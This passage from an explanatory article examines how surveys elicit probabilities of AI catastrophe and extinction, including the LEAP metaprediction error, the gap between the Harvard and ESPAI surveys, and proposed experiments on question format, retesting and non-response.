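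Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 forecasts of exactly zero in the table. Grilo considers these forecasts unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposes the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If so, excluding the zeros removes some of the most sceptical people from the averages. Replacing the seven zeros for AI with a risk of 1 in a quadrillion over the whole period would lower the geometric mean of odds from 0.0055% a year to about 0.0016%, but would barely change the median.

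A graph with an ordinary percentage axis hides most of this disagreement. On a 10-centimetre axis running from 0% to 100%, two of the five answers in the first example, 50% and 10%, would be 5 centimetres and 1 centimetre from the left edge. The other three would all lie within the first millimetre and appear to agree, although the highest of them is 10,000 times the lowest. In the XPT, half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, so half of their answers would fall within the first 0.4 millimetres.

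A logarithmic axis separates these answers, but it cannot show zero. It also puts 10% and 50% closer together than 0.0001% and 0.001%, though the difference between 10% and 50% would matter much more for almost any decision.

### A forecast about a panel, reported as a forecast about AI

A report can also misdescribe what a percentage measures. When Murphy and colleagues published the first LEAP results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But the questionnaire had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% is therefore a metaprediction, a forecast of the panel's later judgment, like the XPT participants' guesses about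 each other's forecasts.

The share of panellists a respondent expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose a respondent puts that probability at 10%. If rapid progress happens, she expects 50 of 100 panellists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20 to choose it anyway, because people will disagree about what counts as rapid. On average she expects 10% × 50 + 90% × 20 = 23 panellists to choose it. A second respondent puts the probability at 40%. He also expects 50 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, but only 5 if it doesn't, so his average is 40% × 50 + 60% × 5 = 23. Both should answer 23%, although the second respondent thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the first does.

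Even then, 23% is the best answer only under the rule LEAP used, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were the size of the error, the first respondent's best answer would be 20% and the second's would be 5%.

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard described the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). The post compares the question to an election forecast. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's probability of winning, which is not 55%.

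The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the original paper described the same question in three different ways. The main text gave the results as the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described them as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked what share of panellists would choose it. Since the researchers had mixed these up, titotal thinks many respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it.

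By 2 December the institute had corrected its paper and announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but it is still impossible to tell how each respondent understood the question.

The institute defended the question itself, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger added that the question separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what that person expects the other experts to say. He also thought the error did not greatly affect the paper's findings, and titotal accepts that it concerned only one of 18 questions.

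The defence works well for events that everyone will recognise. If all the panellists will know whether a volcano has erupted, a person who gives an eruption a 30% chance should expect 30% of them, on average, to report one, so the metaprediction equals the probability. AI progress is harder to judge. A co-author of the paper replied to Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

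Bouchard also objected that respondents had to choose among three scenarios, with no option for "none of these". The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but it would still be the closest match if AI hardly improved. The average expert expected 28% of panellists to choose it, but those panellists wouldn't necessarily all think the scenario had come true.

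Another 23% in the same paper is the share of experts who expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. It is neither a probability nor a metaprediction.

### Conditions and ratios

Headlines often omit the conditions attached to a figure. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the risk that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, defined, as in the XPT, as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The median was 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. An overall estimate would also depend on how likely each kind of progress is. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. A headline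 about "experts' fears of an AI disaster" could quote any of these three figures.

The institute also calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI. With rapid progress, the median share was about 67%. Dividing the median AI risk (10%) by the median total risk (15%) happens to give the same figure, but the two methods can produce different results. Suppose three people put the risk from AI at 1%, 5% and 10%, and the total risk at 10%, 6% and 11%, respectively. Dividing the medians gives 5%/10%, or 50%, but their individual shares are 10%, 83% and 91%, so the median share is 83%.

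### What a report must state

Readers can compare one published figure with another only if both reports state:

- the event, its threshold and deadline, and any condition, such as rapid progress by 2030;
- whether the percentage is a probability, a share of respondents or a prediction of what others will say;
- who answered and when, how the researchers found them, and how many of those invited took part;
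- the exact wording, the response format and any examples that respondents saw;
- which average the researchers used, and what they did with zeros and missing answers;
- how widely the answers varied, preferably with the individual answers attached, so that other people can calculate whichever summary they need.

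## Studies that could explain the gaps

Readers may be unable to explain a report's figure even when it includes all of these details. Kestin and Soares published the exact wording, the answer options and the number of participants for their 2026 survey at Harvard. These don't explain why the audience's mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI.

### Five possible causes of one gap

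About 180 people came to hear Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about a book he co-wrote. The main results cover the 89 who answered the survey both before and after the talk. They chose one of seven labelled ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. About two-thirds of the 89 worked outside academia or had retired. Kestin and Soares name five differences from ESPAI: self-selection, a different population, the instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, ranges instead of free numbers, and a gap of more than two years between the surveys.

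Rounding answers to ranges can't explain the whole gap. The widest ranges span 20 percentage points, so a midpoint is at most 10 points from the number a respondent had in mind. Even if everyone had meant the lowest number in their range, the mean would still have been above 40%. But the ranges may also have changed what people chose, for instance by putting "roughly a coin flip" in the middle of the list.

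The difference in dates probably explains little of the 34-point gap. The ESPAI mean rose by about two points between the 2023 and 2024 waves. At that rate it would have reached about 20% by March 2026, which would account for only four points of the gap. However, a general audience may have changed its mind faster than researchers did.

The added instruction could matter much more. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded and at 10% if governments intervene, and considers the two cases equally likely. She should answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to the ESPAI question. Someone who is sure nobody will stop the companies should give the same answer to both.

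The survey can't separate the effect of self-selection from the effect of population, because nobody surveyed the people who received the invitation but didn't attend. Before the talk, academics and non-academics gave similar answers, as did people with more and less knowledge of the arguments, but all of them had chosen to attend.

A single comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because many combinations add up to 34 points. The instruction might account for 20 points, self-selection for 10 and the date for 4, or they might account for 5, 27 and 2. Some causes could also have lowered the answers, in which case the others would add up to more than 34. Kestin and Soares could have measured the instruction's effect by omitting it for a random half of the audience.

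### A model of one answer

A simple model makes it easier to see which effects a study can measure. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a probability p, the log-odds L are:

L = ln[p/(1 − p)]

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9 and 1 in 15 million has −16.5. Adding 2.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten. Log-odds suit this subject because effects on small probabilities tend to multiply them, and because no change in log-odds can push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

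The model treats the log-odds of a person's answer as a sum:

L = baseline + group + format + event + time limit + date + interactions + person + noise

"Group" is the average difference between types of respondent, and "format" includes any examples shown with the question. An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on another, for example if an odds format lowered the public's answers more than experts'. "Person" is the lasting difference between an individual and the rest of the group. "Noise" is the variation each time the same person answers. Answers of exactly 0% have no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to treat them as falling below some small number.

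Existing studies give rough estimates of several of these effects. The table compares published medians.

| Effect | Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | XPT, extinction from AI by 2100: AI experts against superforecasters | 2.1 | 8 |
| Event | XPT superforecasters, AI by 2100: catastrophe against extinction | 1.7 | 6 |
| Event | XPT experts, AI by 2100: catastrophe against extinction | 1.5 | 4 |
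| Time limit | XPT superforecasters, extinction from AI: 2100 against 2030 | 8.2 | 3,800 |
| Time limit | XPT experts, extinction from AI: 2100 against 2030 | 5.0 | 150 |
| Date | ESPAI, general extinction question: 2024 against 2023 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Format and examples together | XPT public sample, extinction from any cause: percentages against odds | 13.6 | 800,000 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the difference between groups largely persisted through four months of discussion. The estimated effect of the survey date is less reliable, because the two ESPAI waves had different respondents and the median moved between two round numbers that respondents often choose.

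The table also shows that changing the event affects superforecasters' and experts' estimates about equally, but changing the time limit affects superforecasters' estimates much more. This interaction between group and time limit is 3.2 units of log-odds, which is larger than the whole difference between the groups for 2100. The size of the gap between the groups therefore depends on the time limit.

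The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In 2022, the AI experts in the same institute's XPT gave 5% and 12% for an event with the same death toll. It would be surprising if four years of rapid progress in AI had made experts less worried, and LEAP is a different panel, so the drop could come from the change of respondents rather than from experts becoming less worried.

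The personal component and noise are very large together, but no study described so far can separate them. The middle 90% of the XPT's nonzero forecasts for extinction from AI spans 13 units, which is about as large as the effect of the odds and examples on the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Finding out how much of this difference lasts would require asking the same people again.

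### Separating the format from the examples

To find out whether the odds format or the examples lowered the answers of the XPT's public sample, a researcher could randomly give people one of four versions of the question: percentages alone, percentages with examples, odds alone, or odds with examples. If the examples are responsible, they will lower the median even when people answer in percentages, and if the format is responsible, odds will lower it even without examples. The median might also fall only when both are present, perhaps because people need examples to think of a tiny number and odds to write it easily.

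A further version with examples of common events, such as a die landing on five, would help explain any effect of the rare-event examples. If the common events also lowered the answers, seeing any probabilities for comparison might make people more careful. If they raised the answers or left them unchanged, the rare events probably acted as anchors.

The same experiment should include AI researchers, nuclear experts and superforecasters. If every group's odds fell by the same factor, the ratios between groups would stay the same, but the published levels would depend on the format. If only the public's answers fell, the experts' percentages would look more like considered opinions. ESPAI could also compare researchers who have thought a lot about the subject with those who haven't. If answers fell only among those who haven't, that would suggest the percentage box helped produce their 5%.

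If answers were as widely spread as those in the XPT, a study would need about 50 people per version for a good chance of detecting a tenfold change, and more than 500 to detect a twofold change. The XPT had too few AI experts for this, but ESPAI is large enough and already assigns wordings at random. AI Impacts could therefore run most of this experiment within its ordinary survey.

Studies could also include other formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks as "1 in X", which some people misread. For chances below 1%, it suggests that expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may be more useful than percentages. But a fixed denominator is still a hint about the answer, so someone asked to complete "X in 10,000" may never consider 1 in 10 million.

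Some methods that work for ordinary risks would be hard to use for extinction. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes asking cancer specialists to imagine 100 similar patients and say how many would have a certain characteristic. A forecaster using this method for extinction would have to imagine thousands of worlds like ours. The specialists also tried lotteries, in which people typically choose between a bet on the event and a bet with a known chance of winning. These took too long because the researchers needed thousands of probabilities. A study of extinction may need only a few probabilities, but nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet that humanity will die out.

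In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed reversing the question. The researcher gives a likelihood, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the forecaster chooses the number of deaths that matches it. This avoids preset answer ranges and spares the forecaster from writing a tiny probability, though the likelihoods given might still influence the answer.

After polling the British public on causes of extinction, Rethink Priorities proposed asking it a different type of question. Its team also told a reader that it would like more systematic research on how answers vary with the way a question is asked.

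### Asking the same people again

Randomly assigning people to different answer formats shows how the format changes a group's answers, but not which answer each person would stand by. A researcher could find out by asking each person for a percentage and, some weeks later, for odds, with half the sample answering in the reverse order. The researcher would then show anyone whose answers conflict both answers in both notations and ask: "You first answered 5%, or 1 in 20. You later answered 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. Which is closer to what you believe?"

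If most people shown their two conflicting answers chose the lower one, the percentage format probably inflated their estimates. A preference for the higher one would suggest that the odds or examples probably deflated them. Many people might instead choose whichever number they saw last, or say that neither means much to them, which would suggest that their beliefs weren't precise enough to express as a number. The researcher should also vary the order in which the two answers appear, because showing people the conflict is another way of eliciting their beliefs and could affect what they say.

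Researchers can also look for contradictions within one format. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2023 that it would test whether top forecasters can avoid contradicting themselves about extremely small probabilities.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures contradictions in the probabilities that AI systems give. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and someone with inconsistent probabilities can be led to accept one. Changing how the probabilities were elicited, while keeping the events the same, changed how much money the models could lose on such bets. Irrelevant context sometimes made the models less consistent, and averaging several answers improved consistency only modestly. The method doesn't require knowing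 the true probabilities, so researchers could use it with people and with questions about extinction.

Researchers might also use language models to pilot experiments on people cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that models can answer many questions without fatigue, and reports that one matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a model that forecasts accurately may not react to question wording as people do. For example, it could match a superforecaster on elections and still respond very differently to a list of lightning deaths.

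Retesting is the simplest way to separate lasting opinions from noise. The researcher asks the same people the same question again after a few weeks, in the same format and without trying to persuade anyone in between. The correlation between the two sets of log-odds estimates how much of the variation is lasting. If answers have a standard deviation of four units, roughly as in the XPT, noise would typically change a person's odds by a factor of about 3.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 22 at a correlation of 0.4.

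High noise would help explain the very wide spread within groups and the unstable medians of small samples. It couldn't by itself explain a gap between the medians of two large groups, because random changes in both directions largely cancel out.

The Harvard survey is a weak test of how stable people's answers are. When the 89 people answered again about an hour later, after a talk, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. If the changes were random, about as many people should have moved down as up, so the talk probably persuaded some of them, although social pressure may have played a part. Without a group that heard no talk, it is impossible to say how many would have changed their answer anyway. Many people could also remember their first answer.

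### Interviews and people who decline

Two people can give the same number for very different reasons. In a think-aloud interview, respondents say what they are thinking as they answer, and the interviewer asks how they understood the question.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes several habits that such interviews could reveal. One is "humility bias". An imaginary man named Ed is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption within 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Another habit is groupthink, in which one prominent person suggests 5%, others repeat it, and it comes to look like a moderate position.

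The AI researchers' 5% would be weak evidence about AI if many of them reasoned like Ed, but it would at least reflect a judgement about the risk if most described how a disaster might happen and what could prevent it. Interviews could also show how much of a person's ESPAI answer concerns literal extinction and how much concerns "disempowerment". Interviews with the public could test whether people who don't name AI as a cause of extinction have never thought of it or are afraid of looking silly.

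Interviews also have limits, because talking about an answer can change it and people may invent reasons for it afterwards. Some may not believe the figure they give. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests that for some people, talk of existential risk may partly be a marketing strategy. An interviewer would have trouble detecting this.

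AI Impacts could follow up with a random sample of the roughly 90% of researchers who didn't respond in 2024, contacting them individually, offering more money and asking only about extinction. If half of them answered 1% or less, the median for all researchers would be only slightly above 1%, instead of 10%.

If the reluctant researchers answered much like the others, it would be much harder to argue that worried people produced the result. Some would refuse again, so the follow-up couldn't settle the matter completely. But if the people who needed higher payments were steadily more sceptical, those who still refused would probably be more sceptical too. For the Harvard survey, questioning people on the mailing lists who didn't attend would help separate the effect of self-selection from the effect of the population surveyed.

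### Tests on rare events with known probabilities

None of these designs shows which format is more accurate. For that, researchers need events whose probabilities they know. *Judged Lethality* used illnesses, but experiments on extinction need much rarer events, such as giant volcanic eruptions or deaths from lightning. A researcher could randomly assign participants to formats and check which format brought their answers closest to the best scientific estimates.

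The Forecasting Research Institute also proposed testing forecasters on simulated worlds. The researcher builds a model in which a disaster has, for instance, a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and forecasters study how the world works without knowing that number. The researcher can then compare their estimates with the true probability, even if the disaster never occurs. The institute was also testing comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is larger or smaller than that of a lightning strike. People don't have to write a number, but the comparison could anchor their answers, so it should vary between respondents.

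An experiment could show whether good forecasters can reliably tell a probability of 0.000001% from one of 0.001%. The results could matter for policy. The institute notes that some advocates of precaution think society should treat the lower forecast like the higher one if forecasters can't tell them apart, which would make many remote dangers look a thousand times more likely.

Scoring also needs care, because the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, barely distinguishes between small probabilities. In the version Karger and colleagues use, scores run from zero (perfect) to two (worst). If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance scores 1.996, and one who gave it 1 in a million scores almost exactly 2. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which gives the two forecasters −6.9 and −13.8. That score would be minus infinity for a forecaster who gave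 the event a probability of zero.

Tests on real history can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which didn't resolve until 2022. These questions are more like questions about catastrophe than those in most forecasting tournaments, because change was rare and slow. But border changes and the spread of nuclear weapons had precedents, unlike extinction from AI.

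If one format proved more accurate for lightning, volcanoes and simulated disasters, researchers would have good reason to prefer it for extinction. They could not safely correct the published estimates if the best format differed for each. Even a consistent result might not apply to extinction, since Karger and colleagues acknowledge that skills learned on one type of problem often fail to transfer to others.

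### Is there anything to measure?

One could object that better questions won't help because most people have no stable belief about the probability of extinction. titotal also argues that a guess about extinction can be wrong by far more than an ordinary guess. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania can still tell that its population is between about ten thousand and a billion, but they have no comparable lower limit for the chance of extinction from bioterrorism.

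Plentiful data doesn't necessarily help either. titotal extends a trend from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. A slight curve in the trend could make that probability a thousand times lower, because the data cover only a small part of the distance to eight billion deaths. He concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative.

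The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026. They question whether anyone else has reason to accept forecasters' beliefs, even if those beliefs are stable. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can calculate much of the risk from asteroids using physics. For extinction from AI, there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

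Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose research on such forecasts, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project. They worry that governments might impose burdensome policies, such as restrictions on openly released AI models, because of numbers that those governments cannot justify to the people affected.

A common reply is that decisions depend on guesses like these even when nobody writes them down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers also had no large trials to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay, adds that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse.

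This reply shows that governments have to judge the risk, but it doesn't show that a survey median would help them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests using forecasts to choose scenarios for planning, as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Englander, too, accepts policies that would help across a range of estimates. A government that followed this advice would still need to know which estimates to include in the range. It should probably leave out 1 in 30 million if people write that number after reading about lightning but don't believe it.

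Asking people the same questions again later and showing them where their answers conflict would provide the best evidence on whether they hold stable beliefs. If members of the public gave answers that differed by a factor of thousands and were happy with any of them, their medians would mostly reflect how the question was asked. Superforecasters and domain experts might instead repeat the same figures weeks later and defend them in any format. Think-aloud interviews would show whether those figures came from arguments or habit, and the tests on rare events would show whether people can express tiny probabilities accurately.

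Even perfect results wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a person can hold a stable, consistent and clearly expressed belief without good evidence for it. Testing whether experts have special knowledge would require forecasts of AI disasters small enough to leave survivors who could check the forecasts, as Harford suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute now has language models forecast some harms of this kind, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If human experts answered the same questions more accurately than other people, their views on extinction would deserve somewhat more weight, but they would still be extrapolating from disasters that people survived.
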